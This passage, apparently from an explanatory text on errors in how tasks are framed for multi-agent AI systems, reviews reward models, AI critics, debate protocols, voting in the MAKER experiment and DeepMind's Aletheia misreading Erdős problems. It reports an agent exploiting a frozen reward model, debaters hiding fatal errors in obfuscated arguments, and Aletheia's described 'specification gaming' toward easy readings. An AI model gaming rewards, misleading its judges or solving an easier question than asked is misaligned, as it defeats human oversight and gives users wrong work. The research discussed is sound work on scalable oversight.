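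The labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had just received. Above the lowest level, that text was a string of earlier summaries, so an accurate summary of a mistaken summary counted as good work. Wu and colleagues would have preferred labelers to judge against the book itself, using the lower summaries as an aid and checking the original text when in doubt. That would have been closer to recursive reward modeling as Leike and colleagues described it. Wu and colleagues chose the simpler version because GPT-3's context was short and because judging against the book would have complicated both the software and the labelers' job.

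For the final test, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale of 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5 percent of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15 percent, but on average its summaries were significantly worse than human ones. Ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than those for any of the separate tasks, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulated at each level.

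Many of the summaries read like lists of events. One summary of *A Promised Land*, Barack Obama's memoir, never mentioned his presidency. Wu and colleagues also worried about losing themes that a novel builds from small details, such as a growing resentment between two characters. Each detail may be too minor for its chapter summary, so the theme can disappear even when every chapter summary is reasonable. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he had proposed marriage, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wanted a dance. A labeler who had read only the passage might well have approved the summary.

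The root task, summarizing the book, was fine. The errors here are wrong subtask results and the effects of a bad split. But whoever summarizes the next level up receives the marriage proposal as a fact, so it works like a false assumption in that subtask's brief. The people who exposed the losses had read the books. Errors lower down also made the judging less reliable, since labelers agreed with each other less when they were working from incoherent summaries.

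### Reward models that can do without the question

A person can judge only a small sample of an agent's results, so the reward model does most of the scoring. The agent can then exploit any gap between the model's scores and the person's judgment. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Atari games in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game fell sharply.

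Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested how much a reward model depends on seeing the question. A language model wrote several solutions to each math problem, and a reward model picked the best one. In some runs the researchers deleted the problem from the reward model's input, and in others they replaced it with a different problem. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across four tests, which range from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad problems.

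| Reward model | Solutions to choose from | No reward model | Problem shown | Problem removed | Different problem shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama, 8 billion, trained to score final results | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, 8 billion, trained to score each step | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

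Without the problem statement, the Skywork models lost less than half a point, and the Llama models lost two or three points but kept most of their benefit. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is internally consistent.

The last column qualifies this conclusion. Replacing the problem with a different one did more harm than removing it, and with the Llama models it made the choice slightly worse than using no reward model. Changing the numbers in a problem also changed the scores a lot, particularly on the grade-school test. So these models do use the question, and their scores change when it clashes with the solution. But their ranking of several attempts at the same problem doesn't depend much on the question, probably because a worked solution repeats most of the problem.

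Either way, the reward model offers little protection against a mistaken root. If it scores without using the question, it can't distinguish an answer to the right question from an equally tidy answer to another one. If it uses the question, it can check only that the answer fits the question as written, and the regional sales report fits it exactly, including the 2,000 units. These models were fairly small, and a larger one might make more use of the question, but the report would still fit.

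### Whether critics find the real flaw

Written criticism gives a person more information about an answer than a score does. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticize summaries. The criticisms pointed out inaccuracies and important missing information, and *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who saw them found about 50 percent more flaws than people working alone.

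Researchers usually test such methods by checking whether the judge correctly accepts or rejects an answer. They don't check whether she rejected it for the right reason, which matters a great deal for root-framing errors. Suppose a critic persuades the manager to send back the sales report because two percentages are badly rounded. Her verdict is right, since the report is flawed, but the team will correct the rounding and return the same explanation of a fall in sales that never happened.

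The published version of the study, also titled *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), tests the two abilities separately. Its question sets cover medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban, an invented language, and each includes correct and flawed solutions. Experts recorded what was wrong with most of the flawed ones. Models first had to classify a solution as correct or flawed, and then describe the flaw. Another model compared their descriptions with the experts'.

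The models were from 2024 and 2025, and the best of them named the right flaw in 69 to 87 percent of cases on most of the collections. Being good at telling correct solutions from flawed ones didn't guarantee being good at naming the flaw. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at the first task but clearly worse at the second.

In the hardest test, the model had to say what was wrong with an argument that reached the right verdict on whether a computer program worked, but for a faulty reason. The best model succeeded in 40 percent of cases and human programmers in 26 percent. The low human score may partly reflect ambiguity, since the programmers often disagreed. Still, the results suggest that people and models are less likely to notice bad reasoning when the conclusion is correct. The sales report is even harder to judge because every step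 of its reasoning is correct and only the premise is bad.

On the science questions, Recchia and colleagues also gave OpenAI's o3 a correct solution alongside the flawed one. o3 then found the first error 79 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the best model without a correct solution. Someone reviewing a root rarely has such a reference, because a correct solution to the mistaken question has the same mistaken premise.

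None of these tests contains a flawed question. The researchers used only questions that experts had judged unambiguous, which left 222 of 319 items in the medical collection. This is sensible for measuring whether models can find errors in solutions, but it does not show how often they would object to the question itself.

### Debate and arguments nobody can refute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving the critic an opponent. Two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. They narrow their disagreement to a single point that the judge can settle.

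*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a piece of software. One agent writes the code, and a second claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, which relies on an existing code library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge looks up the version and decides the debate without reading the rest of the code. The second agent has uncovered a false assumption about the world that a test of the function on the programmer's own computer might easily have missed.

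Human judges seem to benefit from debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, on debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Replacing the human judge with a weaker model to save money may therefore lose much of the benefit. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) finds that training with debate makes models less prone to gaming their scores, but it leaves to future work the "fuzzy" tasks that have no automatic measure of success. A wrong question is hardest to spot on those tasks.

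Debate has a serious weakness even when the question is right. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that nobody can locate. The honest debater knows that some step must be wrong because the conclusion is false, but can't tell which one. The judge hears one debater say that every step is probably fine and the other say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Honest but complicated arguments produce the same exchange, so she can't tell them from obfuscated ones.

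Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has any prime factors picks a number X and claims that there are none below X and none above it. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater can't reliably know which one to attack without factoring the number, which is far beyond what anyone can do. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could see that one side's proof is much easier to check than the other's. They found the subtler versions that debaters built for physics puzzles much harder to dismiss.

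Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't overturn it. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments.

A root-framing error creates almost the opposite difficulty from an obfuscated argument, in which some step is wrong and the honest debater knows it. In the sales report, every calculation is right, and both debaters may believe the conclusion.

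### The prover-estimator reply

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with obfuscated arguments by changing what each side has to do. A prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, only assigns each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Bob wins if Alice can't find a wrong probability.

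This puts the burden of finding the flaw on the person who made the argument. In the RSA example, Bob can give each of Alice's two claims a probability of one half. She needs both to be true, so she has to show that at least one of his numbers is too low, which she can't do without knowing more about the factors than he does. Bob needs only numbers that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, even if he doesn't know the truth himself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can find such numbers with not much more computation than she uses.

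The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. Suppose that a conclusion requires 100 independent subclaims to be true and each has a probability of 99 percent. The conclusion's probability is then about 37 percent, and if Bob lowers every estimate to 98 percent, it drops to about 13 percent. To win reliably, an honest Alice must split her claim in a stable way, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on that of the conclusion. For example, the argument that a program works because it passes many overlapping tests is stable, since no single test decides the conclusion. If the only efficient arguments for a true claim are unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because a false claim could look the same.

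An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability by the probability of each subclaim given the others. The corrected version, dated July 2026, uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which proposes a newer protocol, likewise describes the result as covering problems that people can split in a sufficiently stable way.

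The theorem is about arguments for an answer and takes the question as given. In the formal model, a question comes from a fixed collection and the first debater answers yes or no. The correct answer depends on fixed instructions for checking proofs, which can call on human judgment at particular steps. Suppose the instructions for the sales question are to verify each region's figures and add them up. The regional explanation then passes, its argument is stable, and Bob has no reason to give any of its subclaims a low probability. Neither player can add a step that compares the counting rules for February and March.

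### Disputing the question itself

Practical debates can be more flexible. Barnes and Christiano considered whether "The King of France is bald" is true or false when France has no king. They avoided this puzzle by having debaters argue over which of two answers is better, instead of whether a statement is true. Under that rule, a debater asked why sales fell can answer that they didn't, and that finance has started deducting returns. The judge can prefer this answer to the regional explanation even though it rejects the question's premise.

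Barnes and Christiano's rules also address a problem that looks a lot like a root-framing error one level down. In the same team's earlier experiments, dishonest debaters often split the problem in the wrong way, then made statements that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. The honest debater had trouble responding because the rules made her pick one statement to attack. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round, asking which answer is better given everything said in that round. The honest debater can choose to argue about that question and explain why a set of true statements is misleading. This lets her challenge how her opponent split the problem, but it doesn't by itself prompt anyone to challenge the question at the top.

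Competition should help with that, because a debater who discovers the change in accounting can win by pointing it out. Training would therefore reward looking for such problems, whereas nobody in a tree of separate workers gains anything by questioning the task. But the incentive works only if one debater thinks of the objection. The team's instructions told judges to accept anything both debaters agreed on, so if the debaters are copies of one model and both assume that sales fell, the judge will assume it too.

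Such objections also shouldn't be too easy to make. In the early experiments, dishonest debaters escaped awkward questions by claiming they were ambiguous or pretending not to understand them. A rule that lets anyone dispute the question would give them another way to stall. The judge would need some way to tell a real problem with the question from an evasion, and the obvious one is to ask the person who posed it. In an online discussion of the experiments, one participant suggested defining a question by how its author, when writing it, would answer queries about what she meant. The participant wasn't sure whether the meaning should include things the author didn't know at the time. This definition would settle whether the manager meant units sold or units sold minus returns, but not what to do about her belief that the two totals were comparable, because she would have confirmed that belief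 if asked.

While preparing arguments for answers they thought were wrong, the experimenters realized that a few of their own physics puzzles were underspecified and that a different answer could reasonably be defended. Having someone build the best case for a rejected answer may therefore be a useful root review by itself. The team hoped to fix such puzzles by rewording them until only one answer was correct, so its debates provide little evidence of how often a judge would accept that a question was flawed.

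## A million checked steps: the MAKER experiment

When the steps of a task are small enough, local checks can be almost perfect. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant, an IT company, and the University of Texas at Austin published *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, used a language model to make more than a million moves in a puzzle without a mistake.

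The puzzle, Towers of Hanoi, starts with a stack of disks on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Reasoning models from early 2025 failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves, according to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025). A few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle, so it is mainly useful for testing whether a language model can follow a long procedure.

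MAKER makes a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for every move. Each call acts as an agent that gets the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. It replies with the next move and the new position, which MAKER passes to the next agent. Several agents answer each step independently, and MAKER accepts the first answer that leads every other by k votes. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, so MAKER accepts an answer if the first three agents agree on it, and otherwise calls more agents.

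Before counting the votes, MAKER discards answers longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. About one in ten answers beyond roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding overlong and misformatted answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

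### How many votes a million steps need

Let s be the number of steps, p the probability that one agent answers a step correctly, and k the lead an answer needs to win. Suppose that all wrong answers to a step are the same, which is the worst case for voting. If errors on different steps are independent, then

P(all s steps correct) = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

The reason is that swapping the correct and wrong votes in any sequence where the correct answer wins by k gives a sequence where the wrong answer wins by k. The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one, because it has k more correct votes than wrong ones. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it equals the odds that the vote settles the step correctly. With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the odds are 970,299 to 1.

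The table gives the lead needed for a 95 percent chance of completing the whole task without an error.

| Steps | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 million | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 11 | 6 | 4 |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very large tasks need only a few more votes per step, provided each step is small. If each agent made 1,000 moves at 99 percent accuracy per move, two agents would rarely produce the same correct sequence, and the expected cost would be about 23,000 times higher.

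It also depends on p being above one half. At p = 0.6, a million steps need a lead of 42 votes. At p = 0.4, voting lowers accuracy. A lead of 3 selects the correct answer 23 percent of the time, and a lead of 10 does so less than 2 percent of the time.

### Steps that many agents get wrong

In two trial runs over the same 10,000 steps, Meyerson and colleagues found no step that the model got wrong both times. But in the full run, one step took 18 votes before the correct answer won. MAKER lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the published wrong answers to this step, the agents read one list backwards. They took disk 14 to be on top of a peg when the top disk was disk 2, and chose the same illegal move. They wrote down the resulting position differently, so MAKER counted their answers as two competing answers.

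In a follow-up, *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the same kind of voting to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of colored checkers swap places along a row. The model was also given the strategy. With 12 checkers on each side, the puzzle takes only 168 moves, but OpenAI's o4-mini with voting solved it in 16 percent of runs. On a few hard steps the model was wrong more than half the time, so more votes only confirmed the mistake. It usually dropped one checker from a long run of identical ones.

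When agents disagree, Pushkin and Abbé's method has the model predict several moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then votes on the predictions for the current move. This raised success to 56 percent and used more than four times as many tokens.

Pushkin and Abbé left out MAKER's step of discarding suspicious answers and doubted that it would catch consistent errors. For this puzzle, the step might have worked better than they expected. MAKER's format check required every disk to appear exactly once in the new position, and a similar count would reject a row with a missing checker. The count helps because it relies on the fact that checkers don't disappear, not on how many agents agree.

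### What the experimenters supplied

Meyerson and colleagues gave every agent the rules, the goal and this strategy:

1. If the previous move did not move disk 1, the smallest, move disk 1 one peg clockwise.
2. Otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve disk 1.

They did this to test execution separately from what they call insight, the ability to work out how to solve a problem. Cognizant describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan". When nobody supplies a strategy, models most often suggest this one, so a model could probably have provided this part of the root. But the experiment started from a correct root, so it could not show what MAKER would do with a mistaken one.

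Such a case is easy to construct, because the strategy works only for an even number of disks. If someone added a 21st disk and kept the instructions, the agents would make 2,097,151 legal moves and build a perfect tower on the middle peg instead of the third. Every agent could follow the strategy correctly and every vote could be unanimous, because the error would be in the root's assumption that the number of disks is even.

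The prompt includes the goal of moving the stack to the third peg. But an agent halfway through is given a partly moved stack and a rule for the next move, and it would need a lot of extra reasoning to work out where the stack will end up.

An agent that did discover the problem would also have trouble reporting it. MAKER would discard a reply for its format if it objected to the strategy without giving a move, and would discard any answer in which the agent thought about the problem for too long. In one published answer, an agent misreads the position, finds three possible moves where the strategy should leave only one, and keeps asking whether there is a mistake until it reaches a limit of 2,048 tokens. Discarding that answer was sensible because the strategy was correct and the agent was confused. If the strategy were mistaken, the same filter could remove the only answers in which an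 agent noticed the error.

### The ceiling set by the root

Let q be the probability that the root is right, and r the probability that execution succeeds if it is. Leaving aside lucky successes with a wrong root,

P(overall success) = q × r

The voting formula estimates r. If q = 0.95 and r = 0.90, the task succeeds with probability 0.855. Perfect execution would raise this only to 0.95.

The formula also helps show where to direct effort. At r = 0.90, the task fails 14.5 percent of the time. Wrong roots account for 5 points of this and faulty execution for the other 9.5, so voting on the steps is well worthwhile. At r = 0.99, wrong roots still account for 5 points but faulty execution accounts for less than one, so more votes on the steps can remove only a small part of the remaining risk.

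### Voting on the root

Agents could also vote on whether the root is right, which can work well if they have different evidence. Suppose instead that they all read the manager's brief about the fall in sales, that 5 percent of such briefs are misleading, and that each voter has a 90 percent chance of drawing the conclusion the brief supports. A single voter is then right with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. The second term covers voters who misread a misleading brief and are right by accident.

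Other voters might also be right 86 percent of the time but make independent errors, because one looks up the accounting rule, another checks the warehouse records, and so on.

| Voters | Majority right, separate evidence | Majority right, same brief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 94.7% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 95% |

Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, prove that as a jury with shared evidence grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and adding jurors makes the jury more likely to convict that person. Similarly, when the manager's brief is misleading, one voter has a 10 percent chance of being right by accident, but the chance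 that a majority of nine voters is right is less than 0.1 percent.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that shared influences cap the accuracy of voting only if they can make the voters worse than chance. More votes can still make up for a badly worded brief that lowers each voter's accuracy from 90 to 60 percent. But if the brief states a false figure and lowers accuracy to 10 percent, more votes only make the wrong answer more likely to win.

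Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording prompts to make errors less alike. That should help when a particular phrase causes the error, but every rewording of "Why did sales fall?" still implies that sales fell. They also suggest using a more varied set of agents, which would help if some models were more likely to question the premise.

Different models often make the same mistakes, however. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. He estimated how many independent votes their answers were worth:

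effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

Here n is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With n = 9 and φ = 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent voters would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may be better for clearer questions and newer models.

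But the problem also appears in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the other models often outvoted it.

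Repeated answers from a single model can be even more alike. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97. Even at 0.53, Kohli's formula limits any number of samples to about 1.9 effective votes.

Small correlations between agents' errors matter when the target error rate is extremely low. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial system that, like MAKER, splits tasks and votes on the steps. They report 3.4 errors per million actions with up to 13 agents, each wrong 5 percent of the time. They measured an error correlation of about 0.08 between agents from different model families, and at that correlation their formula gives an upper bound of about 4,000 errors per million. The formula guarantees the target of 3.4 errors per million with 13 agents only if the correlation is below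 about 0.00005, so their conclusion that the design tolerates correlations of up to 0.99 appears to be an algebra mistake. They acknowledge that voting cannot correct a bias that all the agents share.

### When nobody supplies the strategy

Meyerson and colleagues leave tasks that need insight mostly to future work and expect some uncertainty in such steps to be irreducible. In a preliminary experiment, agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, and other agents voted on the proposals and the solutions. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers. The agents chose how to multiply numbers that the researchers had supplied. The researchers leave open whether every important problem can be split into steps this reliable.

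A plan can fail even when every step succeeds. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) gives the example of a search for the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. A small planning model asked for his mother instead of his father. The search agent correctly answered Anne Livingstone, and the system then looked up her parents and returned Helenor Hay. A vote among search agents would not have helped, because Anne Livingstone was the right answer to the planner's question.

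A vote on the plan could have caught the bad split, because the voters could have compared the plan with the original question. But if the user had typed "paternal" when she meant "maternal", voters who made that comparison would have chosen the plan that led to the wrong woman over the faulty plan, which would have found Helenor Hay, the grandmother she wanted.

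## Google DeepMind's Aletheia: correct proofs of the wrong question

A study of AI mathematics provides one of the few published counts of correct work on the wrong question. In December 2025, Google DeepMind researchers ran an agent called Aletheia on 700 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 of Aletheia's answers were correct proofs, but that 50 of those proved something other than what Erdős meant to ask.

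The problems came from a website that the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched in 2023 to catalog Erdős's questions. Aletheia tried every problem that the site then marked as open. The label means only that, roughly, at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

Aletheia is built on Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning version of Google's Gemini model. One component proposes a solution, a second checks it for errors and a third revises it, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*. The components repeat these steps until the checker accepts a solution or the agent reaches a limit on attempts. The checker works in ordinary mathematical prose, not in Lean. The check is local, so a proof of the wrong statement can pass if the problem is worded wrongly or the checker misreads it the same way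 the solver did.

### From 700 problems to 13 answers

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that came back as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers with a clear grade from people | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Meaningfully correct (part of the 63) | 13 |

A technically correct answer solves the problem under some valid reading of its wording, with at most minor errors. A meaningfully correct answer also addresses the question Erdős intended, either with a new argument or by pointing to a published one.

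Most of the mathematicians who graded the answers weren't specialists in the relevant fields. They first went through the 212 quickly, accepting that some judgments would be unreliable, and kept 27 for closer study. Specialists on the team then examined those and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new. Twelve answers never got a clear grade, in some cases because the question was open-ended.

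Even correctness was partly a matter of judgment. Five mathematicians graded the original answer to problem 1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth thought an important step, which appealed to "standard comparison theorems", was not rigorous enough. They debated it but couldn't agree, so the team used an answer from another run. But Feng and colleagues found the hardest stage was the final one, in which they had to determine whether a solution was already in print and whether it addressed the intended problem. Before that stage, they had counted substantially more than 13 meaningful answers.

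Nine of the 13 already had solutions in the literature. The other four seemed new, though two solved only part of a problem, and the team's experts thought none would make a research paper by itself.

Aletheia's unreliable checker let through 137 flawed proofs. A perfect checker would have rejected those and kept the other 63, but 50 of those 63, or 79 percent, still answered the wrong question. Joseph Myers made a similar point in *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (2026), a Lean forum thread that Justin Asher started. He wrote that having AI systems formalize their own work could help separate the 63 from the 137, but would do much less to show whether the systems had proved anything interesting.

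### Flaws in the wording

Some of the 50 misreadings began with a mistake in the problem statement, either on the website or in Erdős's own papers. Problem 123 on Bloom's site shows how small such a mistake can be. It concerns three whole numbers a, b and c, each at least 1, no two of which share a factor greater than 1. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct numbers of the form aᵏbˡcᵐ, none of which divides another.

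The literal wording allows a = b = c = 1. Then 1 is the only number of the required form, so no sum can exceed 1 and the answer is no. The problem carries a $250 prize, which suggests that Erdős had something harder in mind. Snyder developed a different AI system for such problems and used it to prove the version in which a, b and c are all greater than 1.

Problem 654, which Aletheia did answer, is less clear-cut. The question is whether, given n points in the plane with no four on a circle, at least one point must have close to n different distances to the others. Aletheia found a counterexample with all the points on two lines. For n = 4m, half the points are on the vertical axis at heights 3ᵏ and −3ᵏ, and half are on the horizontal axis at positions 2ʲ and −2ʲ, where k and j each range over the integers from 10 to m + 9.

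A point on the vertical axis is equally far from 2ʲ and −2ʲ, so the 2m points on the horizontal axis give it only m distances. The 2m − 1 other points on its own axis add at most 2m − 1 more, for a total of at most 3m − 1, which is less than three quarters of n. The same count works for points on the horizontal axis. If four of the points lay on a circle, two would have to be on each axis, because a circle meets a line at most twice. By the intersecting chords theorem, a power of 3 would then equal a power of 2, which is impossible here.

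This settles the question as the website stated it. But Erdős had earlier posed a version in which no three points may lie on a line, and that condition immediately rules out the counterexample. Aletheia noted the condition and tried that case too, but got it wrong. Feng and colleagues counted its answer among the 13, as a solution to part of the problem, though a stricter grader might have put it with the 50. However, Erdős left the condition out of a 1997 paper and admitted there that the question was perhaps too optimistic, so he may have meant the question as the website stated it.

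### Problem 75, which Erdős misstated himself

Feng and colleagues devote an appendix to a misstatement that was much harder to find. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines joining some pairs of them. Its chromatic number is the fewest colors needed to color the vertices so that no two joined vertices share a color. An independent set is a group of vertices with no lines between them.

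The website's version of problem 75 is whether there is a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, whose finite parts all have large independent sets. Specifically, for every ε > 0, any part with n vertices must contain an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) vertices once n is large enough.

Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. For any function f, however fast it grows, there is a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which every part that needs at least k colors, for k ≥ 3, has at least f(k − 3) vertices. Aletheia chose f(x) = 2^(2^x). If a part has n vertices and needs k colors, then

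n ≥ 2^(2^(k−3)), and so k ≤ log₂ log₂ n + 3.

Vertices of the same color form an independent set, and the most common color covers at least n/k of them. For example, if n is 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, k is at most 9, so at least a ninth of the vertices form an independent set. For any positive ε, n/(log₂ log₂ n + 3) exceeds n^(1−ε) once n is large enough, which completes the proof.

The proof is correct, and the problem it solves isn't trivial. But the team learned from outside experts that the intended problem also requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ vertices. Lambie-Hanson's theorem, in the form Aletheia used, doesn't limit the number of vertices. Another internal model had solved a stronger version of the misstated problem, except for one step that the team had to repair. The graph in that solution has more than ℵ₁ vertices, so it doesn't answer the intended question either.

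Bloom's site had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated it. He had stated it correctly in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi, and in another paper from 1995. Checking the site against its source would therefore not have revealed the missing condition, but comparing that source with the other two papers would have. Feng and colleagues mention a similar flaw in problem 124, which was easier to spot because that problem's solution was trivial, unlike problem 75's.

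### Missing definitions and easy readings

Some of the 50 cases came from misstated problems. More often, a technical term had several accepted meanings, and nobody had given Aletheia the definitions on Bloom's site.

One such term is convolution, a way of combining two functions f and g. Additive convolution adds up f(a)g(b) over all pairs of positive whole numbers with a + b = n, while Dirichlet convolution uses the pairs with ab = n. If both functions always equal 1 and n is 7, the first gives 6 and the second gives 2. A correct proof about one may not answer a question about the other. This kind of mistake should be easy to prevent, since the researchers could have included the site's definitions in the prompt.

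According to The Decoder, the researchers describe the misreadings as a form of "specification gaming", in which the model systematically interprets questions in whatever way makes them easiest, even when a human expert would see that the interpretation is wrong.

The counts alone can't show whether Aletheia tends to choose easy readings. Even if it picked readings at random, it would prove the easy ones more often, and because it stops when the checker accepts a proof, its accepted answers would over-represent easy readings. A better test would be to supply the site's definitions and count how often the agent still answered the easier question.

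### How a forum repaired problem 728

A misreading can be quick to fix if people notice it. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes a case from January 2026 that didn't involve Aletheia. The problem is to determine how large the gap a + b − n can be for whole numbers a, b and n such that a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!.

Without further conditions, this is easy. If a = n, the two products are equal for any b. For example, if n = 10, a = 10 and b = 7, both products are 10! × 7! and the gap is 7. The gap grows without limit as b increases.

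On 4 January, Kevin Barreto, who also worked on the Aletheia study, announced a proof. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had produced an informal argument, which Harmonic's Aristotle system turned into a Lean proof. But the website's statement of the problem was vague, and it wasn't clear whether Barreto had solved the version Erdős intended. Participants in the site's forum agreed to treat the proof as a partial result.

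By then they had also agreed on what the problem should be. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. The model replied that it could, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof. For any ε between 0 and ½ and any positive constants C₁ < C₂, the theorem gives infinitely many examples in which

εn ≤ a, b ≤ (1 − ε)n and C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n.

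The first condition excludes the easy examples with a = n.

Sothanaphan calls this the first Erdős problem regarded as fully solved by an AI system on its own. That description is fair for the proof, since Barreto confirmed that he had not passed on any human mathematical observation, but people had decided which theorem would count as a solution. Within another week, AI systems solved problems 729 and 401, and variations of the same argument turned out to work for both.

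In the sales example, the agents could have asked the manager what she meant. Erdős died in 1996, so the forum had to infer his intention from an unclear statement. The participants could have been wrong, but they chose an interpretation openly, before anyone called the problem solved.

### Why 79 percent is not the rate of misreading

The 79 percent is a share of the correct proofs only. Of all 200 graded answers, at least 50 (25 percent) addressed the wrong problem. The true share may be higher, because some of the 137 flawed proofs may also have started from a misreading.

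Agents solve hard questions less often than trivial misreadings of them, which raises the share of correct proofs that answer the wrong question. Suppose an agent misreads 20 of 100 problems and proves 90 percent of the misread versions, but solves only 5 percent of those it reads correctly. It will produce 18 correct proofs of the wrong statement and four of the right one, so 82 percent of its correct proofs will answer the wrong question. If a better agent misreads just as many problems but solves half of those it reads correctly, the share falls to 31 percent.

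Old open problems are also especially prone to this error. If the intended question were easy, someone would probably have answered it decades ago, and the problem would no longer be open. Many of the problems that remain are easier to answer as literally worded than as intended. In the Lean forum, Ralf Stephan blamed Erdős's habit of leaving assumptions unstated, which often makes it impossible to get an unambiguous statement from his writing alone. A manager's brief about last month's sales hasn't been selected in this way, so there is no reason to expect 79 percent of correct reports on such briefs to answer the wrong question.

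A surprisingly easy solution should make a reviewer suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the solution answers the wrong question. Some of these problems were open only because few people had looked at them. Aletheia found a simple counterexample for problem 397, which turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089. Both answers count among the 13.

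### OpenAI's October 2026 proofs

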